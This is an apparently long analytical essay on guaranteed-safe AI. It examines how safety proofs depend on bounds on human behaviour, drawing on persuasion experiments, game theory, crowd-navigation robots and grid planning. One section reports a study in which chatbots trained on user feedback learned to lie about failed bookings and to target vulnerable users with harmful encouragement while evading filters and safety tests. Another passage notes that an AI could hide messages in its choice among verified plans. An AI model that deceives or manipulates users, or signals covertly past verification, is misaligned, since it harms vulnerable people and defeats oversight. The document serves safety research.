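The margin requires two things that the data do not supply. The first is a radius that is safe at the start. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest making it large enough for any policy the machine might use, which amounts to a worst-case bound. The second is β, a limit on how strongly people react. The researchers offer a way to estimate β from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate. There may also be no useful β for a person who panics when a car crosses some threshold.

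### Persuasion by language models

A language model can influence people by giving them reasons, while a robot arm influences them through its movements. There is now a good deal of evidence that giving reasons works. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. For one model, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

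The researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 candidates at each turn and send the one that scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one. The chatbot became more persuasive by choosing among things it could already say, which is the selection effect in practice. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a system under pressure to persuade may enlarge the errors that a bounded-rationality envelope limits.

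Models are more persuasive than people in some comparisons. In the immigration experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with chatbots shifted opinion by 0.203 scale points, and a video of a human advocate shifted it by 0.135. The video lasted at most a minute and was not interactive, so the comparison favors the chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking with AI systems and by 9 after talking with other people.

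A safety proof is usually about what people do, which their opinions predict poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to talk with a model and then offered them a real petition to sign under their own name. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause.

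The result matters most for safety cases that depend on an assumption about how often people do something. If a safety case assumed that at most 10 percent of operators would approve an unusual request, a shift as large as the one in the second study would raise that figure to about 30 percent. It is unknown whether people would shift that far on a request that required more of them, because the participants were paid to take part in the conversation and signing required little. The measurements also don't set an upper limit on the shift, since later models may be more persuasive than the ones tested.

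### Training that finds the vulnerable few

A model can learn to manipulate people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a model with ordinary safety training and repeatedly trained chatbots from it to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence.

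In a further test of the therapy chatbot, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognize them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An average rate can hide how often vulnerable people break a bound. Suppose 2 percent of people are vulnerable and break it in half of their conversations, and nobody else does. The overall rate is 1 percent, but a system that can choose whom to contact could raise it to 50 percent by contacting only that group. A bound therefore has to hold for the people the system may select, and a random sample of the public does not represent them.

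Two attempts to prevent the behavior had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no differently from the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

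Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the manipulation resulted partly from how the researchers wrote the users' feedback. Williams and colleagues reply that manipulation requires only a small minority of real users to give exploitable feedback. That seems a modest assumption, but no one has measured how much harm would result among real users.

### Remedies

A designer can choose to bound only what people are physically able to do. This suits machines that do harm by hitting people, though the wide set of possible behaviors makes the system conservative. It doesn't help much when the harm depends on a person's decision, because an operator is physically able to switch off an alarm or send money to a stranger, and the bound has to allow for both.

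Limiting the information in the system's output directly reduces the selection effect. A system that can send b bits can choose among 2^b messages. If each message would make people break the bound with probability at most q, the chance that at least one of them would is at most 2^b × q, whether or not the messages' effects are independent. With q at one in a million, a system that sends 10 bits has 1,024 messages, and the chance is at most about 0.1 percent. With 20 bits, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee. Choosing among 12 replies seven times in a row allows about 36 million combinations, or about 25 bits, so the argument cannot cover an ordinary conversation.

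The bound can cover a system that only answers yes or no to a plan that people wrote. The count of bits has to include everything the system controls, such as when it answers and whether it answers at all. Bits also add up over repeated use, so one bit a day comes to 20 bits in 20 days. Someone also has to justify the value of q.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the objection that a highly intelligent AI could hide dangerous effects in solutions that pass verification. A narrow output also bears on this objection, because if many plans satisfy the specification, the AI can hide a message in its choice among them. A designer can reduce that freedom by requiring one particular plan, such as the shortest, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The verifier then has to check that the plan is the shortest, which may be much harder than checking that it is safe.

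Penalizing induced change means lowering the machine's score when people behave differently from how they would have behaved without it. That difference is hard to measure. A penalty on changed opinions would have missed much of what happened in the petition study, where opinions and signatures did not change together. The machine may also learn to cause changes that the measure does not detect, as the chatbots did when a filter removed the more obvious manipulation. Some influence is also the purpose of the system, as when a navigation app changes someone's route.

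It is easier to limit changes in the machine's own behavior, which the designer can observe exactly. Prinster and colleagues do this by capping the ratio between new and old policies, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do it by adding a margin for each change. These limits still need an assumption about how people respond to a small change. They should also be hard limits rather than penalties, because a machine will incur a penalty whenever the gain is large enough.

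The remaining remedy is to prove safety for every response that any policy could provoke. The consistency condition then holds automatically, and no search can find a policy that breaks the bound. For physical machines, this may reduce performance only moderately. In Pandya and colleagues' simulations, the worst-case controller took 0.7 seconds longer than SLIDE and completed almost as many tasks. The remedy works much less well for an adviser whose users may do anything in response, because almost any advice has some possible response that ends in harm. The designer has to restrict what users can do with the advice, for instance by requiring a second person's approval or making the action reversible, and then prove safety for everything that remains possible.

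## Extending bounds from individuals to groups and societies

A safety proof for an adviser with one user needs a bound on one person's behavior. A system that balances a power grid or directs traffic affects millions of people at once, so its safety proof must also include an assumption about how their actions combine.

### Combining many individual bounds

The simplest assumption is that every combination of admissible individual behaviors can occur. If each person's admissible behavior set contains everything that person will do, the set of all combinations contains everything the group will do, even if people copy each other or conspire. The combined bound is therefore sound, but it allows for a perfectly coordinated crowd.

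Suppose a grid operator serves a million homes, each with one electric kettle (the numbers are invented). If any combination of kettles can be on, the operator has to be ready for all of them at once. Now suppose each kettle is on 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then about 10,000 are on at any given moment, and the chance that more than 10,500 are on is below one in a million.

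| Assumption about the homes | Power the operator must have ready |
|---|---|
| Any combination can occur | 3,000 MW |
| At most 20 percent act together, the rest independently | about 625 MW |
| All act independently | about 32 MW |

Assuming that people act independently makes the bound about a hundred times smaller, but the assumption fails when people respond to the same event. When England's World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended in 1990, demand on the British grid jumped by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers left their televisions.

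Imitation has a similar effect. If each person who withdraws their savings from a bank prompts 0.9 others on average to do the same, ten initial withdrawals lead to about 100 in total. If each prompts more than one other, the run can spread to nearly everyone. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion in one day in March 2023, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits.

Data on individuals don't reveal this danger. Suppose each of a million people exceeds their bound on one occasion in a million, an average of one person per occasion. If they act independently, the chance that more than ten exceed their bounds at once is about one in 100 million. But the individual rates would be the same if a different group of eleven people exceeded their bounds together on one occasion in eleven, or if all million did so on one occasion in a million.

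The middle row of the table is a compromise, and using it requires evidence about the largest share of homes whose behavior one event can change. A year of meter readings from a million homes contains billions of measurements but only a few major football matches. For this purpose, N in the 3/N rule is the number of matches.

### The price of anarchy

Incentives can narrow the set of combinations without an assumption of independence. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable by directing everyone. Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that an upper bound on this ratio applies to every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one will occur.

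The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. Everyone therefore takes the narrow road, which then takes an hour.

If a planner could assign the roads, the average time would be

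(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then need an hour and half need 30 minutes, so the average is 45 minutes. The lecture slides *Congestion and traffic routing* work through the same numbers and arrive at a price of anarchy of 1/(3/4), or 4/3.

Selfish routing takes at most 4/3 as long on average as the best possible routing, in a network of any size, if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and the time on each road is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Under these conditions, a planner who shows that the best possible routing of a city's commuters takes 45 minutes on average can conclude that selfish routing takes at most 60 minutes on average.

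This conclusion depends on how congestion affects travel time. If the time on the narrow road grew with the tenth power of x, all the drivers would still use it, but the best average would be only about 17 minutes, and the ratio would be about 3.5. The limit also covers only the average, which can be low even when a few people wait for hours. A safety specification that protects each person would need more than this limit.

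### Roughgarden's smoothness argument

The assumption that millions of people will reach an equilibrium is strong, because they may never do so. Roughgarden shows that the proofs of many bounds on the price of anarchy barely rely on it.

Write C_i(s) for the cost to person i when everyone's choices together are s, and C(s) for the total. Let s* be another set of choices, such as the best possible one. Suppose each person in turn considers switching alone to their part of s* while the others stay with s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s and s*, the sum of the costs they would face satisfies

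Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s),

where s_−i stands for the choices of everyone except i. Roughly, this limits how much people's choices can hurt each other. If s is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching alone, so

C(s) = Σ C_i(s) ≤ Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

Moving the last term to the left gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*), as long as μ is below 1.

Pigou's roads satisfy the condition with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. Let x be the share of drivers on the narrow road now and y the share in the alternative plan. A driver who switches alone still finds x on the narrow road, so the average cost of switching is 1 − y + yx. The condition requires

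1 − y + yx ≤ (1 − y + y²) + ¼(1 − x + x²).

This is true because yx is at most y² + x²/4 (the difference is the square of y − x/2) and 1 − x is never negative. The resulting bound is 1/(1 − 1/4), or 4/3.

*Learning in Games* (2016) lists the same pair of values for all networks of this kind in which each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. When there are few enough drivers that each one affects traffic, the values are 5/3 and 1/3, and the bound rises to 5/2.

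The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to say that nobody would do better by switching to their part of s*. People who choose repeatedly and have low regret satisfy nearly the same condition on average. If R is the sum of everyone's average regret, the average total cost is at most

(λ C(s*) + R)/(1 − μ).

For the commuters whose best possible average is 45 minutes, an average regret of 3 minutes raises the limit from 60 minutes to 64.

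People can have low regret even when their choices are not independent. Commuters may all listen to the same traffic report or copy their neighbors, and the limit still holds if each does about as well over time as they would have on their best fixed route. But the limit does not cover any particular morning, and it hardly applies to an evacuation, which people may go through only once.

People may also settle for a route that is slower than their best one. Suppose each person's cost is at most (1 + ε) times the cost they could get by switching. For the game with few players, Roughgarden's argument gives a bound of 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). The bound is about 2.9 if people accept routes up to 10 percent slower than their best, and 5 if they accept routes up to 50 percent slower. With these values of λ and μ, the argument gives no bound once ε reaches 2.

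Some games are not smooth. Roughgarden's example is a network that its members build, each paying for their own links. A mixture of two sensible plans may disconnect the network, which has infinite cost, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Researchers have bounded the price of anarchy in the equilibria of such games by other methods, but those bounds do not automatically extend to people who are still learning.

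### A few malicious participants

The effect of malicious participants depends heavily on the game. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, consider souvenir sellers in Paris who choose a location each day. A seller with low regret gets at least half of her fair share of the sales, no matter how the others behave. With five sellers and 1,000 tourists, she averages at least about 100 souvenirs a day. Intuitively, she could have set up next to a successful rival and split that rival's customers.

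Blum and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of games that includes choosing sites for facilities. People with low regret achieve at least about half of the best possible total benefit, even when any number of players who behave arbitrarily join them. But Blum and colleagues also note that in other games, these added players can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

Road traffic is much more fragile. Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, gives each player the same small probability of being malicious, meaning that they only want to delay the others. If D is the expected number of malicious players, the worst-case ratio is above D + 2 and at most

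D + (3 + √(5 + 4D))/2.

If ten malicious players are expected, the limit rises from 2.5 to between 12 and 15. In the game that proves the limit is at least 12, the malicious players can be a vanishingly small share of the total. They do so much damage because each of them can use every road at once, which an ordinary driver would never want to do. A designer can prevent this attack by limiting how much of the network one participant can occupy.

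*Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) compares one attacker who controls a share of the traffic with many tiny, independent attackers who together control the same share. The two behave identically if each extra car adds no more delay than the one before. If each extra car adds more delay than the one before, a single attacker may gain by switching all of its traffic between roads at random. Independent attackers cannot do this, because their random choices average out to a steady flow.

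Malice can even help. Babaioff and colleagues describe a game in which a spiteful player inspects the others, even at a loss to itself, and the threat of inspection makes them cooperate. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer find that malicious players can improve the outcome of a game about installing anti-virus software if the other players are very risk-averse. A safety proof can't rely on this benefit, since there may be no malicious players.

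### Planning for a reasonable worst case

Governments and central banks often have no usable model of how millions of people will behave, so they choose a severe scenario and prepare for it.

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, the responsible government department excludes highly unlikely variations and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which outside experts then challenge.

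Covid-19 far exceeded one of these scenarios. The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and for other new infectious diseases, with several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 belonged to the second category and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That toll was within the range for influenza, but preparations for influenza did not fit a different disease. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

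The opposite happened with swine flu in 2009. The government's reasonable worst case in July was 65,000 deaths, which it cut to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. The disease killed 457 people in the UK, and critics accused the government of overreacting. An independent review found the response proportionate, but a House of Commons committee later complained, in 2011, that the worst-case figures had led to sensational reporting. A low death toll does not show that the scenario was implausible when the government chose it.

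Bank stress tests use a similar standard, "severe but plausible". The Bank of England sets the scenario, the large banks estimate their losses under it, and the Bank checks the estimates. In the 2025 scenario, the British economy shrinks by 5 percent, unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, house prices fall by 28 percent and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8 percent. The banks have an interest in a mild scenario, so it helps that they do not choose it, whereas developers who use IEEE 2846 still pick most of their own limits.

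A scenario is one point in the set that a proof would need to cover. Surviving a 28 percent fall in house prices implies surviving a 20 percent fall if losses always grow as prices fall. The same reasoning fails for interest rates, because some banks lose money when rates rise and others when rates fall. The US Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the test, failed the next year after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds.

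### Where advocates of guaranteed-safe AI draw the line

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI do not propose proofs about whole societies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as best suited to areas with solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, and less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions when the law of large numbers does not average them out. The essay names electrical grids and supply chains as good fits and rules out chatbots, on the grounds that safety in open-ended conversation is too hard to specify.

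This distinction is sensible, but averaging works only if people don't all act the same way at once. Even a power grid, one of the favored examples, has surges in demand like the one in 1990. Operators can handle them because they have long records of demand and can keep power in reserve.

One skeptical reader of the essay asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and useful. The same reader complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. In response to the last complaint, the essay argues that many narrow applications could still secure much of the infrastructure that a dangerous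 AI might attack.

ARIA's programme has moved further from modelling people. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to fund specialized ones. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

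According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme plans to move on from cybersecurity to areas such as energy, transport and supply chains as the tools mature. For epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the behavior of whole populations matters most, it aims for scientific models that people can inspect and combine, not certified autonomous systems. It suggests that verifiers may have to check whether such models are consistent instead of correct.

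ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May 2026 offers £20 million for verified security software and for a team of testers to try to break it. The call focuses on "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. A proof can allow for every message an attacker could send and still leave the software useful, so the proof needs no narrower bound on the attacker's behavior.

The call excludes social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into helping. It estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. By that estimate, most of the cost comes from attacks outside its scope, many of which depend on what people can be persuaded to do.

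### What a proof about a society would have to assume

A proof about the million homes would need a limit on how many of them can act together and on how many people behave maliciously or outside their individual bounds, as in the protocols that tolerate a certain number of colluding or faulty participants. It would also need a model of how separate actions add up to harm, such as the travel times in Pigou's example or the amount of demand that causes a blackout.

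The model of harm is the easiest of these to defend when physics determines the result, since engineers can measure how much load a power line can carry. It is harder to defend for bank runs, because nobody knows in advance how much fear will start one. The limit on joint action is probably the hardest to defend, because the relevant events are rare and new kinds keep appearing. Online banking and social media gave Silicon Valley Bank's customers ways to follow each other in withdrawing money that older records of bank runs don't cover.

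The system being proven safe can also cause people to act together. If a million homes follow the same automated price signal, the operator can no longer assume that at most 20 percent of them will respond at once. The consistency condition then applies to the whole population, so measuring one household's response is not enough.

Designers can sometimes enforce a limit on joint action instead of assuming one. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers for electric cars to delay changes in charging by a random time, up to ten minutes by default. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers respond to the same price drop, demand rises by 7,000 megawatts over ten minutes, or about 700 megawatts a minute, instead of all at once. A proof can rely on this slower rise even if every car owner wants to charge at the same moment, as long as few owners switch the delay off.

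## Checking that some useful action can still be proven safe

Random delays on car chargers work because a regulator can require them in every charger sold. Most designers cannot enforce a narrower bound on human behavior, so they have to use one they can justify. They then need to check that the machine can still do its job under that bound, and robots in crowds often cannot.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

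*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect forecasts would not guarantee a robot a safe path through a crowd. Suppose the robot knows exactly which path each person will take, and these paths do not depend on what the robot does. The robot then has to fit its own path into the space left over. Each additional person takes up some of that space, so in a large enough crowd there is no free path. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around the whole row, although they might have let it through. Uncertainty about the paths can only make this worse. A robot that is unsure where people will be in five seconds has to treat a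 patch of floor around each of them as occupied, and the patches soon merge.

The argument also applies to worst-case bounds. A sound bound includes the paths people will actually take, so a plan that is safe for every path within the bound is also safe for those paths. Therefore, if no plan is safe for the actual paths, no plan is safe for every path within the bound.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. A robot could assume that everyone will give way to whatever path it picks, but Trautman warns that such a robot would be too aggressive and potentially dangerous. His model instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then makes combinations of paths less probable if they bring two of them close together. For each pair and each moment, it multiplies the probability by

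1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α is the strength of the effect. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they touch, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at a distance of 3h. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination. If someone keeps walking toward it, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around.

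Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they collected 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. They counted these runs as unsafe:

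| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts people's destinations, no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, simpler forecasts | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation and forecasts of destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner without cooperation often chose paths close to the walls, which the robot could not steer precisely enough to follow. A planner that finds no safe path can therefore be dangerous as well as slow. A fourth planner drove straight ahead at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed too likely. It had no unsafe runs, but it stopped making progress when the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators using remote control were always safe and got through denser crowds.

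These results show that modelling cooperation helps, but they don't give a bound that a proof could use. Even the best planner was unsafe in about one run in five. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. Cooperation also depends on people noticing the robot. Patrons hardly noticed an earlier, slimmer version in denser crowds, so the researchers made it bulkier and gave it a sun hat.

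*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) computes a cooperative plan that treats people's responses as uncertain, because a robot that expects one definite response from each person is too assertive. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away from areas where people are likely to trap it, without assuming they will cooperate. It aims only to make the robot freeze less often, in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

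*HiCrowd* (2026) reports no collisions or freezing in 20 trials in a busy science museum, where the robot often had to navigate around about ten people. A supervisor held the robot's handle throughout, and 20 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of 14 percent. Such results are also hard to compare because many demonstrations do not report tests at controlled crowd densities, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out.

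A proof could account for cooperation by using a policy-dependent bound, but the consistency condition would then require everyone in the crowd to give way as assumed, and one person looking at a phone could violate it.

### Crossing a corridor

Even a reasonable bound on how people move can easily stop a robot. Suppose a robot takes 3 seconds to cross a corridor, and people may walk along the corridor in either direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. Anyone within 4.8 metres on either side could reach the robot's path before it finishes crossing, so 9.6 metres of corridor must be empty before the robot starts.

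If people are scattered at random with an average of λ per metre, the chance that this stretch is empty is e^(−9.6λ). The last column assumes that people rearrange themselves completely every 10 seconds:

| Average number of people | Chance that the robot may start | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10 metres | 38% | 16 seconds |
| One per 2 metres | 0.8% | 20 minutes |
| One per metre | 0.007% | 41 hours |

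Real people often walk in groups, which leaves larger gaps than random scattering does. But a proof that works in a quiet corridor is still useless in a busy one, even though the bound is the same and the mathematics is correct.

### How to detect a vacuous guarantee

The designer has to set a minimum level of useful work, such as crossing the corridor within two minutes in 95 percent of attempts, and check whether a provably safe policy achieves it. A safety score can't reveal that a guarantee is vacuous, because a parked robot scores perfectly. Showing that the safe set isn't empty is not enough either, because it may contain only situations in which the robot stands still.

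Safety has to be proven for every behavior in the admissible set, but it makes more sense to measure usefulness on recordings of ordinary behavior. Someone could stand in the robot's way all day, so a robot required to finish its task whatever people did would almost always fail. In Hu's crossing scenario, where even the simulated person was hostile, the filter that ignored beliefs finished only 37.6 percent of trials.

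When the robot fails the test, the designer can repeat the test using what people actually did in each recording instead of the bound. Suppose everyone in the crowded corridor was standing still, and the robot needs only 1 metre of free space. It could then have crossed 37 percent of the time instead of 0.007 percent, so the bound's conservatism causes nearly all of the loss, and a narrower bound might help. If the robot still cannot move in the repeated test, the crowd is blocking it, and only cooperation or a change to the task will help.

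The verifier can also report which behavior rules out each useful action. In the corridor, for example, a person 4 metres away might turn around and walk straight into the robot's path. The designer can then look for evidence that people never do this, or decide that they might and leave it in the set. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor such a behavior, a better verifier might still find a proof, so the guarantee isn't necessarily vacuous.

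### What caution costs in practice

Some drawbacks of a worst-case bound have little to do with the people it covers. With the values used earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), cars at 20 metres per second keep a gap of 40.4 metres, and a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour. Human drivers manage roughly 2,000 on a busy road, so the rule would reduce the lane's capacity by about a fifth.

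But those values assume that the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, while the front car may brake at 8. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake at 6, the gap would fall to 22 metres and the lane could carry about 2,670 cars an hour. That would require better brakes or a drier road, but no change to the bound on the human driver. The calculation covers only a steady stream of cars. In mixed traffic, human drivers may keep moving into the gap, and the RSS car has to fall back each time.

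Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured what a safety filter costs in a competitive game. One four-legged robot tries to reach a line while another tries to stop it, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot to play with the filter already in place. For comparison, they trained other robots without the filter and added it only afterwards. The results in simulation were:

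| Training method | Won, no filter | Won, with filter | Safe, no filter | Safe, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the round after a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Train with the filter in place | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

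Adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four robots by 10 to 22 percentage points. These robots kept proposing unsafe moves, which the filter interrupted. The robot that had trained with the filter learned to avoid these interruptions. Much of the apparent loss in performance from caution may therefore occur because the planner does not account for its own filter, and better training can recover it without narrowing the bound on human behavior.

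In a symmetric version of the game, the robot trained with the filter was also hard to exploit. Its strongest opponent won only 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other robots. But the researchers chose that opponent from the nine methods they had trained, and an opponent designed to beat this robot might do better.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter does not hurt performance in such games if both players commit to safe moves. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so players can still make any safe change of strategy that would help them. An equilibrium with the filter is therefore still an equilibrium among safe strategies without it. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who plays recklessly, and the trained filter was imperfect, since the robot still violated safety in about a tenth of games.

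The researchers also ran ten trials in each role against a human opponent. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in seven trials as attacker and seven as defender, and was safe in eight and nine, respectively. As defender, the robot trained with a limit on violations was safe in all ten trials and would have ranked first on safety alone, but it never stopped the human because it passively crossed the field.

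### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI expect its proofs to be vacuous for most tasks that matter. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that being conservative about the world model gains little, because the model must still distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. He borrowed another critic's example of computer code that may contain a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to defenders. If the model cannot distinguish code with a zero-day from safe code, a cautious system will never run any code, and Greenblatt thinks that making this distinction takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

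Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, replied that many properties can be proven without a complete model. Engineers can prove that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it, and that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the whole climate. Skalse suggests that proving that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer might similarly require only a modest model.

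The zero-day example omits the possibility that the AI supplies a proof along with its code. The checker then doesn't have to find the flaw, because it rejects any code without a valid proof, including some safe code. Greenblatt accepts that checks like this improve safety, but asks whether a world model would allow anything useful that conventional verification tools do not. Skalse answers that a detailed model of the human body could be used to prove whether a chemical is harmful, but nobody has built such a model. ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity fits Greenblatt's doubts, since formal verification already works there.

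The cryptography example is sound, but it applies to people only in special cases. A protocol, like the software in ARIA's call for proposals, can stay useful even if people can send it any input. But the robot in the corridor has to stop if it allows for everything a person might do, and a pedestrian cannot give a car a proof that she will stay on the kerb.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers an example between these extremes. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without predicting the course of a disease. This check would rule out some helpful gene therapies but still permit many other DNA sequences. However, the check would be sound only for harm that involves entering cells, and not, for example, for a sequence that makes bacteria produce a toxin.

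Greenblatt also questioned the related proposal to consider many possible models of the world at once: "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" Skalse replied that models can differ in their details and still match on what matters. For example, a randomly chosen building almost certainly has a door, even though nobody can guess its floor plan. In the corridor, a million forecasts could all imply that someone 20 metres away will not arrive within 3 seconds.

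In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a cautious system of this kind. Their simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determined how rewarding each option was. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. Each of the 1,024 possible lists served as a theory of the world.

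The agent's guardrail rejected any option that was too dangerous under at least one credible theory. A theory was credible if its probability was at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories. If three theories have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, α = 0.1 keeps the first two and α = 0.01 keeps all three.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few options and explosions were common. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

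Greenblatt's worry was therefore justified in this case, even with about a thousand theories instead of a million. For the guarantee to hold with 95 percent probability when all 1,024 theories start out equally likely, α must also be very small, below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The test was hard, however, because high rewards were themselves the danger, so the theories often disagreed about the most attractive options. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent.

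### Repairs that keep the worst-case claim

A designer who finds that a guarantee is vacuous can change how the machine operates without changing the bound. Slowing down, the usual suggestion, works for a robot arm that needs to be able to stop, but it makes things worse for the corridor robot, which would spend longer in people's way. A protected island in the middle of the corridor would help, because each half of the crossing takes 1.5 seconds and needs only 4.8 empty metres. With one person per 2 metres, the average total wait falls from 20 minutes to a little over 3, even though the robot has to wait twice.

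Gates that hold people back 4.8 metres from the crossing would keep them apart from the robot. Someone who had just passed one gate would need 6 seconds to walk past the other, and the robot would then need 3 seconds to cross. Each crossing would close the corridor for 9 seconds, so forty crossings an hour would close it for 6 minutes. The worst-case claim still holds as long as nobody climbs over the gates, but the delay now falls on people instead of the robot.

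A verified fallback reduces what the robot has to prove before it moves. Suppose the corridor robot can stop within half a second, and the specification counts contact as harm only if the robot is moving. Before each short movement, the robot only has to prove that it can stop before a person reaches it. A person covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so about 1.6 metres must be empty instead of 9.6. With one person per metre, the chance that the robot may start rises from 0.007 percent to 20 percent.

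The proof has to cover the whole system, not just the fallback. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes certifying the combined behavior of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that with short horizons, the next proof also has to be ready sooner. If it isn't ready in time, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

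A short horizon is enough only if the fallback stays safe after the horizon ends. A stopped robot can block a fire exit, a power grid cannot simply stop, and a medicine may harm a patient years after they take it.

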